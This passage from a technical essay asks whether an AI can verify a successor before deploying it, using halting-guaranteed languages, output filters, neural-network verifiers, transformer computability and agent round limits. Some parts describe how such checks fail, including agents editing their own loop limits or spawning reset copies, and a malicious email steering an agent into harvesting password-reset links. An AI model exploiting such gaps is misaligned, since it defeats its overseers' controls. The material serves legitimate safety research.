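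Chess also limits a program to moves on the board. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do in the game but knows that it won't upset the board. An agent that can run any command on a computer has no such obvious boundary, so A would have to establish one separately. At the other extreme, the principle fails in games as simple as noughts and crosses, where we already know the best move.

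According to Arbital, a system must therefore approve its successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. It can still prove general statements, such as "whatever the successor observes, its action will leave this file unchanged". Theorists who study agents that build similar agents make it a rule to mention a successor's actions only in statements about all or some of them.

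### Forecasting a model before anyone trains it

We expect Deep Blue to win partly because of its record. A successor that nobody has trained yet has no record, so its developers must forecast its abilities from other models. One way is to extend the trend in benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a single scale and finds that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending that trend gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. The calculation does not include the causes of the trend, so it would miss a slowdown, or a speed-up if AI systems began to do much of the research.

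Trends in test scores have misled people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that many tests meant to challenge models for years reached near-perfect scores within months. Once A scores 98% on a test, B can't beat it by more than two points, however much more capable B is. Scores may also not be comparable over time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast milestones and became an audit of the evidence. It found that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the old scale, testers changed their procedures, and many observations came from a few sources.

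AI models make such forecasts too. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 predicted that the best score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test covering many academic subjects, would rise from 56.8% to 74% by October 2027. It is too early to check that prediction.

Small training runs offer a second method. Developers fit a scaling law, a formula for how a language model's loss (its error in predicting the next piece of text) falls with size and training data. The usual form is

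L(p, d) = ε + a/p^α + b/d^β,

where p is the number of adjustable weights, d is the amount of text, and the other symbols are constants estimated from small models. If the formula holds, developers can predict the loss of a model they haven't trained.

The best-known forecasting error came from an influential 2020 study, which concluded that model size should grow much faster than training data. Several early language models were therefore trained on too little text, and a 2022 study found that size and data should grow at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the trouble with forecasting from small models to poor tuning. The researchers fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on one of 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations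 the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256.

Even then, they warn that extrapolation compounds small errors. Suppose the part of the loss that more computing can remove shrinks in proportion to c^(−0.1), where c is the amount of computing, and someone estimates the exponent as −0.09. The forecast for that part will be about 2% too high after a tenfold increase in c and about 7% too high after a thousandfold increase.

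Users care about performance on tasks, though, and its relationship to loss is less regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Results also depended on details of the set-up, and scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another. The researchers add that better methods may overcome some of these problems.

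The later paper *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is more optimistic, reporting that accuracy on several popular benchmarks rises predictably with the computing used in training. Both findings could be right, since a law that fits some tests may fail on others. The exceptions matter most for a gate, because a dangerous ability could be one of those that appear suddenly.

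Developers can sometimes forecast that two models will be equally capable without knowing what either can do. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss. If that holds, developers could compare two designs for B by their loss alone, but they would not learn from this whether B can write a working virus.

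Once B exists, it may be possible to check it faster than by running it on every task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes measurements that need only one pass of the model over an expert's recorded solution. These were enough to rank models on new tasks, including models not used to choose the measurements. A ranking would help A decide whether B is better, but it doesn't show what B will do. If B is strong enough to find a method the expert didn't think of, the recording won't contain it.

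## Does it help to allow only successors that are guaranteed to halt?

A gate that runs B to see what it does may never finish. A designer could prevent this by accepting only successors that are guaranteed to halt. No gate can recognise every program that halts on all inputs, but A could write B in a restricted language whose rules ensure that every program halts, and a compiler could check B's text against those rules. How much easier this makes B to predict depends on how strict the rules are.

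### Languages without endless loops

The strictest option is a finite-state machine. It has a fixed list of states, reads its input one symbol at a time, and follows a table that gives the next state and the output, if any. One example is a ticket barrier that is either locked or open. A program can find out whether such a machine can ever output X by following the table from the starting state until it finds no new states, then checking the outputs listed for the states it found. This finite search covers inputs of every length. A similar search can compare two machines by feeding both the same symbols and listing the pairs of states they reach together. Machines with 10 and 12 states have at most 120 pairs, and if their outputs match at every pair they can reach, they will always behave alike.

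But these machines can do very little. None of them can check whether the brackets balance in texts of arbitrary length, because that requires counting the open brackets, and a machine with finitely many states can only count up to a fixed limit.

Primitive recursive programs are much more capable. They can use unlimited memory and contain loops, but the number of repetitions must be set before each loop starts. A program can repeat a step n times, for example, but it can't run an open-ended search that stops only when it finds something. Multiplying, sorting a list and testing whether a number is prime can all be done within this limit.

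Total typed languages go further. A type is a label, such as "whole number" or "list of whole numbers", that fixes what kind of data a function takes and returns. Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, proposes a language of this kind with three rules:

- Every basic operation must return a result. Even 0/0 needs a value, and Turner chooses 0.
- A data type may not contain functions that take that same type as input, because a programmer could use them to build an endless loop.
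- A function may call itself only on a part of its input. A function that adds up a list, for example, may call itself on the list without its first item.

The third rule excludes some familiar algorithms, such as quicksort, which calls itself on newly made lists of smaller and larger items, not on parts of the original list. Turner replaces it with treesort, which can make the same comparisons. He estimates that about 80% of ordinary algorithms already obey the rules, and he conjectures that programmers could rewrite the others without making them slower. Because functions can take other functions as input, the language can express some functions that grow too fast for any ordinary primitive recursive program. It can express every function that can be proved total from the usual axioms of arithmetic, a result Turner credits to Gödel.

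An operating system is supposed to run forever, but it can still be written in such a language. Turner treats it as a function from an endless stream of requests to an endless stream of responses, and requires only that each response arrive after finitely many steps. Some proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs, use languages of the same family. In these languages, a type can state a theorem, and a program of that type is a proof of it. An endless loop could pass as a proof of something false if the language allowed it.

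Guaranteed halting also makes programs easier to reason about. Turner notes that in an ordinary language we can't assume that e − e = 0, because e might never produce a value. If every program halts, A can use ordinary algebra in the proofs the gate requires, without first showing that each expression finishes.

### Halting programs that are still unpredictable

If B belongs to any of these classes, the gate can find its output on a given input by running it, although the wait may be longer than anyone can afford. Questions about all inputs are harder. Take any program p and input w, and write this program:

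```
C(n):
    run p on w for at most n steps
    if p has stopped, output "X"
    otherwise, output 0
```

C's main loop runs at most n rounds, so C is primitive recursive and halts on every input. It outputs X for some n if and only if p halts on w. A method that could decide, for every primitive recursive program, whether it ever outputs X would therefore solve the halting problem. So would a method that could decide whether two such programs behave alike, because C behaves like the program that always outputs 0 if and only if p never halts on w. Total typed languages can also express C, so both questions are undecidable for them too.

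The difficulty arises in ordinary programs. For example, a program could take a number n and output X if n is an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and 0 otherwise. A student could write this program, and it always halts. Nobody knows whether it ever outputs X, because that would refute Goldbach's conjecture, which is unresolved.

| Kind of program | What is its output here? | Does it ever output X? | Do these two behave alike? |
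|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-state machines | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Primitive recursive programs | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Total typed languages | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| All programs | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Rice's theorem holds only in part for these restricted languages. For example, "outputs 1 on the input 0" is a non-trivial behavioural property, and running the program decides it. Rice extended the theorem to programs that always halt, but that version concerns the whole set of outputs a program produces, so it doesn't cover a question about one input.

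*Church's Thesis and Functional Programming* (Turner, 2006) explains that in a total typed language, a program can decide whether two expressions are equal by simplifying each until no rule applies and comparing the results. This doesn't contradict the last column, because the method tests for a narrower kind of equality than giving the same result for every input. Suppose a language defines addition by the rules n + 0 = n and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. The expression n + 0 simplifies to n, but 0 + n can't be simplified, because neither rule applies until n has a value. The method therefore treats the two as different, even though they give the same result for every n.

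Improving a program is no easier to automate. According to a blog post by egdaylight, Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie showed that there is no perfect algorithm for improving code in LOOP, a language that expresses exactly the primitive recursive functions. This holds even if improvement means only reducing the number of instructions or the depth of nested loops without slowing the program.

### A language that cannot run itself

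Let L be a language in which every program halts, and suppose someone has written an interpreter for L in L itself. Given the text of a program p and an input x, interp(p, x) returns p's output on x. If L can also add 1, it contains the program

D(x) = interp(x, x) + 1.

Running D on its own text gives

D(D) = interp(D, D) + 1 = D(D) + 1,

which no number satisfies. In an ordinary language the same definition is harmless, because D(D) simply runs forever. In L it must return a number, so the interpreter can't exist. If A is a program in L, it therefore can't evaluate every program in L.

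Turner doubts that this matters much. A slightly stronger language can contain an interpreter for L, a third language can contain an interpreter for the second, and so on. The theorem also allows a compiler for L written in L, because a compiler translates a program without having to run it.

Suppose every successor must be a program in L, and a program again scores 1 if it outputs 1 on the input 0. A gate written in an ordinary language can then run A and B on 0, wait for both to stop, and compare the results. This gate always halts, and it is sound and complete for successors in L. The successor that Moser and colleagues built to defeat every gate has to run the gate, and by the theorem no program in L can run this one. If the gate were itself in L, the same construction would defeat it.

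The restriction therefore allows a guarantee that is impossible for arbitrary successors, provided that the gate is more powerful than anything it checks. The guarantee covers only chosen inputs, though, and the gate may take a very long time to run. Everything B can use must also belong to L. A coding agent that can run any command could run a copy of the gate, even if its own code followed Turner's rules. The designer must also keep the gate outside the systems it checks. If each system had to contain the gate for its own successor, every gate would have to be weaker than the last.

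### Brown and Palsberg's exception

*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presents a self-interpreter for F-omega, a typed language in which every program halts. Many researchers had taken the theorem to mean that no such language could interpret itself.

The self-interpreter for F-omega avoids the contradiction through the way it represents programs. Ding and Zhang (2024) explain in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* that each program e has a typed representation, which is also an expression in F-omega. The interpreter, `unquote`, turns this representation back into e. A diagonal program would have to apply `unquote x` to x, so x would have to be both the representation of a function and a valid input to that function. This was possible in the proof about L because every program's text was the same kind of data. In F-omega the type checker can reject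 the combination, so the proof fails.

Andrej Bauer's *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016) shows that Brown and Palsberg's conditions permit a self-interpreter for System T, a much simpler total language, and for practically any total language that can express numbers and pairs. Bauer wrote that he had "abused the definition", and that their interpreter has good structural properties which his lacks. A commenter, András Kovács, objected that there is no way within the language to tell whether one of Bauer's representations came from a real program or is random data. Bauer took the result as a reason to look for a better definition of a self-interpreter.

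Another commenter, Dan Doel, distinguished interpreters of this kind from self-reducers, which take the representation of a program and return the representation of its fully simplified form. These interpreters do less, because they only recover the program from its representation, and the language then runs it as usual.

Ding and Zhang also considered an interpreter closer to those programmers use, which receives every program as the same kind of data, checks its types, and returns either an error or the simplified result. If the language can also join the text of a program to the text of its input, the contradiction returns, and F-omega can't contain such an interpreter. A gate would normally be in this position, because it receives B as a file. The usual remedy is again a limit. Brown's *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose* describes a self-reducer, written in System T itself,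 that uses "fuel" to limit how much simplifying it can do.

### How much longer do programs become?

*System T of Higher-Order Recursion*, a textbook chapter, describes every program in System T as coming "equipped" with a proof that it terminates. An ordinary program can leave that proof out. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) draws attention to a 1967 theorem by Manuel Blum, which implies that the ordinary program can be enormously shorter.

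Let L be a total language that can express any finite table, and let f be any function that an ordinary program can compute, such as f(n) = 1,000,000n. The theorem implies that some ordinary program of length n computes a function that L can also express, but only with a program longer than f(n). To prove it, we use the recursion theorem to write a program that knows its own length:

```
P(i):
    obtain the text of P, and let n be its length
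    list every program in L of length f(n) or less
    if the list has an i-th program, run it on i and output the result plus 1
    otherwise, output 0
```

P always halts, because the list is finite and every program on it halts. P differs from the i-th program on the list at input i, so no program on the list does what P does. But P outputs 0 on all except finitely many inputs, so a lookup table written in L can reproduce it. If P is 2,000 characters long, the shortest version in L has more than two billion characters.

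This matters less than it seems, because practical computations already have time limits. Turner describes a "sledge-hammer approach" that works for any algorithm whose running time we can bound in advance. The programmer adds a counter that starts at the bound and decreases by one at each step. In the same way, a program in L can run any ordinary program for up to 10^30 steps. It needs only the original program's text, a step-limited interpreter of fixed length, and the number 10^30, which takes a few characters to write. A computer performing 10^18 steps a second would need about 32,000 years to reach that limit.

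P can be so much shorter than its equivalent in L only because it runs for longer than any limit that a reasonably short program in L could compute. If a short program in L could bound P's running time, combining it with the step-limited interpreter would give a short version of P in L. Any program that anyone will ever see finish has such a bound, so writing it in L adds only a fixed amount of length. The main drawbacks are that it runs more slowly and the code is less natural.

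### Building an AI from verified parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume a judge, a computable function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A system is aligned, in their sense, if the judge returns "true" for its output on every input. No program can decide this for arbitrary systems, so they propose building systems that have the property from the start.

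Designers would begin with a finite set of parts that they have proved to be aligned, and operations that preserve alignment, and use only systems built from these. They could build infinitely many such systems, each with a proof of alignment. But parts that are safe separately may not be safe together. If each of two parts outputs at most 10, a third that adds their outputs can reach 20, so the designers have to prove that every permitted way of combining parts preserves the property. Melo and colleagues show that combining finitely many parts that always halt gives a system that always halts. They don't provide a similar set of parts for good behaviour, and they leave the application to language models for future work.

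The second construction by Melo's team is a filter. The judge examines each output the system computes, and if it disapproves, the filter substitutes a prepared output that the judge accepts. The result is aligned by construction, and nobody has to analyse the system behind the filter. The method requires that the system and the judge both halt, and that an acceptable output exists for every input. For a chatbot, that output might be a refusal, but an autopilot may face situations in which no prepared response is safe. The method also requires a judge, and the team acknowledges that defining one is the main practical difficulty.

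A judge that sees one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several, such as a dangerous program sent in harmless-looking pieces. Melo and colleagues recognise that a guarantee about one output of a model doesn't extend to an agent loop, in which a program calls the model repeatedly. They propose a counter that forces the loop into a final state after a fixed number of rounds. They suggest a limit such as 2^80 steps, which would take two weeks at 10^18 steps a second. They also suggest having about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine each one.

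Melo's team overstates its result in writing that making halting decidable also makes alignment and other non-trivial properties decidable. The program C always halts, yet when inputs can be of any length, no method can decide for every such program whether it ever outputs X. The team's argument works only because it also fixes the input at L bits, which leaves 2^L cases to check. The team accepts that checking all of them may be intractable, and that a system which always halts may still be misaligned.

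### Is such a system still general?

Gumbau Mezquita rejects this restriction in his June 2026 paper. He grants that anyone can in principle check a single finite system exhaustively, but argues that a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might turn into. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no program can decide, for every property, whether it holds in all finite configurations. Gumbau Mezquita also requires a system's behaviour to have stopped changing before its lasting safety can be certified, and he calls such a system "narrow" and no longer general.

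Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that checking each size separately can't guarantee a property for all sizes, much as running C on each n never establishes that it won't output X. But the theorem rules out only a single method that works for every property, so particular guarantees can still cover all sizes. Melo's filter works for a system of any size, as long as that system halts and can't alter the filter. A designer can also cap B's size, which leaves finitely many configurations, though usually far too many to check one by one.

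Gumbau Mezquita's definition requires a general system to be able to compute anything computable and to modify itself without restriction, which rules out any system that always halts. He also writes, wrongly, that a system becomes Turing-complete, meaning able to compute whatever a Turing machine can, as soon as it can multiply whole numbers repeatedly. Primitive recursive programs do this in loops of fixed length, and they always halt. His contrast between narrow, decidable systems and Turing-complete ones leaves out these programs, which fall between the two.

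If "general" means able to do the range of work that people do, a limit on running time takes away very little generality. An agent in a total language could write programs and run each of them for up to 10^30 steps, which would take longer than a human lifetime. The limit also does little to help a gate check successors, because almost any agent can meet the requirement by adding a step counter.

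Restrictions that make B's behaviour easy to predict take away more of its abilities. A finite-state machine small enough to search completely couldn't do a coding agent's job. A less severe restriction is to let a system modify itself only through a small, fixed set of permitted changes. Gumbau Mezquita notes that his theorem may not apply to such a system, although the system gives up some capacity to improve. A fixed output filter, like the line that deletes every X, is a mild restriction of this kind, and the gate can compare two files to check that B has kept it.

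## Is a neural network easier to predict than an agent that runs in a loop?

A single pass through any language model has a fixed length, so it always halts. In one pass, the model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each token that might come next. A chatbot adds one token to the text and runs another pass on the result. An agent loop calls the model repeatedly, with memory and tools, until some stopping condition is met, so the loop may not have a fixed length.

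### One pass

A pass consists of multiplications, additions and a few other simple functions, in an order that the network's design fixes. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, counted the operations for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. Every input of 17 tokens took exactly 109,243,372,873 operations, whether it was a question about renewable energy or an equation. That is about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of the model's 3.2 billion weights on each token.

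The network's output on a given text is therefore decidable by running the network. A predictor with a copy of the weights can repeat the pass, and the running time is known in advance. At 10^12 operations a second, the 17-token pass takes about a tenth of a second. The diagonal program fails here for the same reason it fails against a time limit.

In practice, chatbots usually pick the next token at random according to the probabilities, so a predictor needs the same random numbers to get the same text. Computers also round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and occasionally the most probable token.

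### Every input to one pass

Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10^86 possible texts of 17 tokens. Nobody can run the model on all of them, so a guarantee about every input needs another method.

Researchers studied this first for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. If we fix which units are on, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check over a whole range of inputs. But n units allow up to 2^n on-off patterns. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input in a given range makes such a network break a given rule is NP-complete. They tested their verifier on networks that advise drones how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units, which allow up to about 2 × 10^90 patterns.

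Verifiers avoid listing the patterns by calculating bounds. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU units, one of which receives x and the other −x. The network adds their outputs, and the rule is that the sum never exceeds 1. Each unit outputs at most 1, so a crude bound on the sum is 2, which doesn't prove the rule. The verifier then splits the range into two cases, which together cover all of the infinitely many inputs. If x is 0 or more, the unit that receives −x outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, the unit that receives x outputs 0, and the sum is again at most 1.

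The best current tool, α,β-CROWN, combines a refined version of these two steps with fast parallel hardware. It came first among 13 tools in the 2026 contest that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each question had a time limit, and the limits for one set of questions could total at most six hours. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one and got nothing for running out of time, so answering "unknown" was the better choice when in doubt.

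The contest still included the small collision-avoidance networks, as well as VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, and a network's inclusion in the contest doesn't mean that any tool can answer every question about it. A typical question concerns one image and small changes to it, such as whether the classifier still recognises a handwritten digit when every pixel changes slightly. The largest chatbots have thousands of times as many weights as VGG16, and nobody has a formula for most of the rules we would like them to follow.

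Even a finished proof may not hold for the real network, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network rounds. Ladner's team reports that an input very close to the boundary of a rule can violate the rule in one calculation and satisfy it in another. The organisers can make the results repeatable by using the same software version each time, but they acknowledge that this doesn't settle which result is right.

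### Transformers and long texts

Language models use a network design called the transformer. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that read a whole text in one pass and either accept or reject it, as a spam filter might. They ask whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. Many safety questions take this form, such as whether a filter accepts any message that contains a banned word.

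| What the transformer and its texts are like | Is there any text it accepts? |
|---|---|
| Exact numbers, texts of any length | Undecidable |
| Numbers whose digits increase slowly with the length of the text | Undecidable |
| Texts of at most n tokens, n written as a tally | NP-complete |
| Texts of at most n tokens, n written in binary digits | NEXP-complete |
| A fixed number of bits per number, texts of any length | Decidable, but NEXP-hard in some cases |

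The question can be undecidable even though every pass ends, because a text can be the record of a long computation. In the proof by Sälzer's team, the text lists square tiles row by row, and the transformer checks that neighbouring tiles fit. A tiling can represent a Turing machine's run, with one row for each step, so a text that the transformer accepts exists only if the machine halts. A single pass can check this record even though it couldn't carry out the computation itself. The primitive recursive program C, which always halts, was unpredictable over all inputs for a similar reason.

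Real transformers fall in the decidable rows of the table because they use a fixed number of bits per number and have a maximum input length. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Sälzer and colleagues point out that these results concern methods that always give the right answer. Existing verifiers for transformers may answer "unknown", so they can succeed on particular networks however hard the general problem is.

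### What repetition adds

Suppose a program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. The result of one step is easy to predict. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1, and the number climbs as high as 9,232 along the way. Nobody has proved that every starting number leads to 1, so nobody knows whether a program that repeats the step until it reaches 1 always stops.

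A language model runs repeatedly when it writes out intermediate steps before an answer (chain of thought). *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this isn't enough to make one fixed transformer Turing-complete if the transformer stores its numbers with a fixed number of decimal places.

The proof works with any task in which repeating part of the input keeps changing the answer, such as adding up 1 + 1 + 1 + ... A transformer combines earlier tokens in a weighted average, and it calculates the weights by dividing by a sum over all the tokens so far. With q decimal places, that sum overflows once it exceeds 10^q, and the weights all become 0. Rounding also makes the signals that mark each token's position repeat after some number of places, C. So if the addition problem is long enough, adding another C copies of "+ 1" doesn't change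 the calculation of the next token or any token after it. The transformer then gives the same answer to two problems with different totals.

This happens only with very long inputs. If q is 4, the proof needs more than 100 million repetitions, far more than present models can read at once. The proof also assumes that the model can read a text of any length. A real model can't, and its weights are fixed, so without outside memory it has finitely many states. Any endless run must therefore eventually repeat, as it would on a computer with fixed memory.

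Qiao's team has only partial results for transformers with unlimited precision. They prove that changing one token in a text of length n changes the final output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers. This bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, but changing a single digit can still change the answer to a long sum. So such a transformer can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length if each correct answer token must score higher than every alternative by a fixed margin. It is an open question whether it could without that requirement.

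Adding memory and a few tools lets transformers imitate any Turing machine. Qiao and colleagues define an agent with two transformers, one that decides whether to continue and one that works out the next step. Simple tools fetch the relevant part of the memory and write the result back. To imitate a Turing machine, the agent keeps the machine's tape in memory and carries out one step of the machine in each round. The transformers need to be large enough to hold the machine's table of instructions, but they don't grow with the input. Since a universal Turing machine has a fixed table, one such agent can run any program. This proof is unnecessary for agents that can use a command line, because they can write a program and let the computer run it.

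The team also compared the two designs on 1,300 arithmetic problems with up to 30 operations. In one design the model answered in a single response, and in the other it worked out one operation per round and had a tool write the result into the expression before the next. At 30 operations the loop was more accurate by 18 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Across all the problems, one model, GLM4.5-air, improved from 72.9% to 83.4%. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but its failures to follow the required format rose from 11 to 90. On short problems the loop sometimes did worse, since each extra step is another chance to go wrong. The experiment shows that a loop can extend what a model does reliably, though these were not the strongest models of 2026 and no finite test can establish Turing completeness.

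### Why other papers call transformers Turing-complete

Several earlier papers seem to contradict Qiao's theorem. Jorge Pérez and colleagues (2021), Lijia Yu and colleagues (2025), Qian Li and Yuyi Wang (2025), and Moritz Brosamle and Stephan Eckstein (2026) all prove that transformers can, in some sense, reproduce the results of any Turing machine. In each case, something increases as the computation gets longer.

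| Result | What increases with the task |
|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | The number of digits in each number |
| Brosamle and Eckstein | The size of the network and, very slowly, the number of digits |
| Yu and colleagues | The depth of the network, exponentially |
| Li and Wang | The amount of text the model can read at once |
| Qiao and colleagues, for agents | The memory outside the model |

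These results are consistent because they describe different machines. In the papers on bounded inputs, the designer may choose a new transformer for each input length, whereas Qiao and colleagues require one that handles every length. Once a model is finished, its operator can easily increase only one quantity in the table, the outside memory, by adding a disk.

Sikka and Sikka argue that a language model can't correctly carry out any task that takes more operations than a single pass performs, and that agents have the same limit. If so, an agent would be about as easy to predict as a single pass. But their bound applies to producing one token, and a loop can run as many passes as the task needs. A model that adds one column of digits per pass can add numbers of any length if something keeps track of its position. They reply that each pass still has the same limit and that models' token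 budgets are too small for many hard tasks. The budget is a real constraint, but it depends on what the operator will pay for, not on the network's design.

### Can anyone assess an agent in advance?

At the opposite extreme, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, that agents with memory and tools are Turing-complete, so predicting whether one will take a dangerous action amounts to solving the halting problem. They conclude that this undecidability "renders risk pre-quantification impossible."

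The proof that no perfect checker exists for arbitrary agents repeats the HaltHarm argument about containing a superintelligence. It uses an agent that simulates a Turing machine and deletes the computer's files if the machine halts. Neither argument rules out an imperfect checker or one built for a particular agent, and an operator has to assess only the agent in use.

Withholding permission to delete files would make this agent safe, just as blocking the harmful instruction made HaltHarm safe. Shi's team objects that checking actions one at a time isn't enough, since a harmless command that lists files may help a later command delete them. But the later command must pass the check too.

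A harder example of theirs is an agent with permission to read email, which it could use to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. No list of permissions separates the two uses, and a malicious email might make the agent switch from the first to the second. This is a good reason to distrust fixed permissions, but the difficulty doesn't come from undecidability, and neither does the difficulty of telling a harmless bank transfer from a harmful one.

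Shi and colleagues propose a rule that allows an action only if the system's trust in the agent, divided by the risk of the action, exceeds a threshold. Before the agent takes an action, the rule needs a number for how destructive that action could be, so they too rely on assessing some risks in advance.

### Limits on the number of rounds

An operator can restore a bounded horizon by limiting the number of rounds. Liu (2026) proves in *λ_A*, for a small formal language that describes agents, that a loop with a limit of n ends within n rounds if every call to the model or to a tool ends. A computer has checked the proof. But a tool that runs any program the agent writes may never finish a call, so it needs its own time limit.

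Liu also derives a limit on cost. An agent limited to 20 rounds, with a model that costs $0.01 per call, will spend at most $0.20. The formula counts one call per round, but a round can include both a model call and a tool call, so Liu doubles the limit in his tests. One research agent made 15 calls out of a possible 40.

The proof also assumes that each round continues the loop at most once. If every round could instead start two copies of the agent, each with one fewer round left, a limit of 20 would allow 2^20 − 1 rounds, or just over a million. Agents that delegate work to other agents therefore need a limit on the total number of rounds as well as on the length of each chain.

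Even with these limits, the agent's behaviour depends on text that isn't in its program. Suppose an agent may take 20 rounds and reads 1,000 tokens from the web in each. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it could read more than 10^102,000 different sequences. Nobody can check them all, or tell from the agent's code which one the web will supply. The agent's predecessor can still test it on recorded pages, or prove that it never exceeds its budget, whatever it reads.

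### Loops without limits in real agents

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches an agent's code, without running it, for loops that have no effective limit. The tool draws a graph of the model calls, tool calls and transfers between agents, finds the cycles, and checks whether each cycle has a limit. A language model then discards the cases that look harmless. In 6,549 GitHub projects, the tool reported 74 loops. Two of the researchers examined each one and confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

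The tool checks whether the code contains a limit that would stop a loop, not whether the loop will ever stop, so it doesn't solve the halting problem. A loop without a limit may always stop in practice, since the model usually outputs a signal when the task is done, but Hou's team did not run the agents to find out. The danger is that stopping then depends on the model, or on a tool or web page that an attacker may influence.

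Popular frameworks for building agents already offer limits on rounds, but developers leave them out, switch them off, or put them in the wrong place. A limit on an inner agent doesn't help if an outer loop keeps restarting it. In one project, a planner prompted the model for a plan until the reply had the right format, with no limit on attempts. An assistant published by NVIDIA kept prompting the model for "a real output" whenever the reply was empty, adding another message to the conversation each time. The most common faults were unlimited retries (17 cases), unlimited tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14).

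The 47 projects are about 0.7% of the sample, but the true share is probably higher. The researchers found seven more loops when they checked reports from other tools, and they did not examine a random sample of the projects their tool had cleared. In three runs, the first stage found the same 340 candidates, but the language model filter kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops.

Liu's survey produced a much higher figure. A checker based on the formal language found that 786 of 835 agent configuration files from GitHub, or 94.1%, were "structurally incomplete". But many files leave out settings that the accompanying code supplies, which explained 23 of the 50 reported errors that Liu checked by hand. Only 88 files, about 11%, showed no way of stopping. Some of those may also have a limit elsewhere, which would help explain why Hou and colleagues, who also read the code, found so few projects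 at fault.

A gate can often check whether B's loops have limits by reading B's code, without predicting what B will do. But a limit inside that code is weak protection if B can edit the code or start a fresh copy of itself with the count reset to zero. The gate can rely on the limit only if a program outside B does the counting and includes the copies in its count.

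## Do probabilistic predictions escape the diagonal argument?

Nobody can list every text an agent will read, so a gate may have to estimate the probability that B will misbehave instead of answering yes or no. Probabilities seem to weaken the diagonal argument, because neither outcome refutes a 70% forecast. But Wolpert's bound on error rates shows that tolerating some mistakes doesn't always remove a limit on prediction. Whether randomness helps depends on what is random and who can see it.

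### A gate that tosses coins

Suppose the gate V tosses coins while it examines A and B, and always halts, whatever the outcomes. Suppose also that for every pair of programs, V accepts a real improvement with probability at least 2/3 and accepts anything else with probability at most 1/3. Running V many times and taking the majority verdict would then make errors as rare as we liked.

Proposition 1 of Moser and colleagues rules it out. Since every run halts, V can toss only a limited number of coins for a given pair. An ordinary program can therefore try every sequence of tosses and calculate the exact probability that V accepts. If V tosses three coins, for example, there are eight equally likely sequences, and if six of them lead to acceptance, the probability is 3/4. Suppose the program accepts when the probability is at least 1/2 and rejects otherwise. Given V's error limits, it would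 always be right, so it would be a sound and complete gate that always halts, which is impossible by Theorem 1.

The successor that defeats V uses the same calculation. It works out the probability that V accepts it, then outputs 0 if that probability is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. As before, A scores 0. If the successor outputs 0, then at least half the time V accepts a program that is no improvement. If it outputs 1, then more than half the time V rejects a real improvement. A gate that ignored both programs and tossed a single fair coin would be wrong half the time on any candidate, so no coin-tossing gate has a lower worst-case error rate than a fair coin.

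Moser's team notes that a 1956 result by Karel de Leeuw and colleagues extends the proposition to gates that halt with probability 1 but could in principle go on tossing coins forever. Random tosses can still prevent whoever writes B from predicting a particular verdict, but they don't let the gate settle any question that an ordinary program couldn't. The proof doesn't take running time into account, though. If V tosses 200 coins, B has to try 2^200 sequences, or about 10^60, unless it finds a shortcut.

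### A lamp that does the less likely thing

The lamp that did the opposite of the prediction on its card can be adapted to a forecaster that publishes a probability. Each morning the lamp reads the published chance that it will come on that day. It comes on if the chance is below 50% and stays off otherwise.

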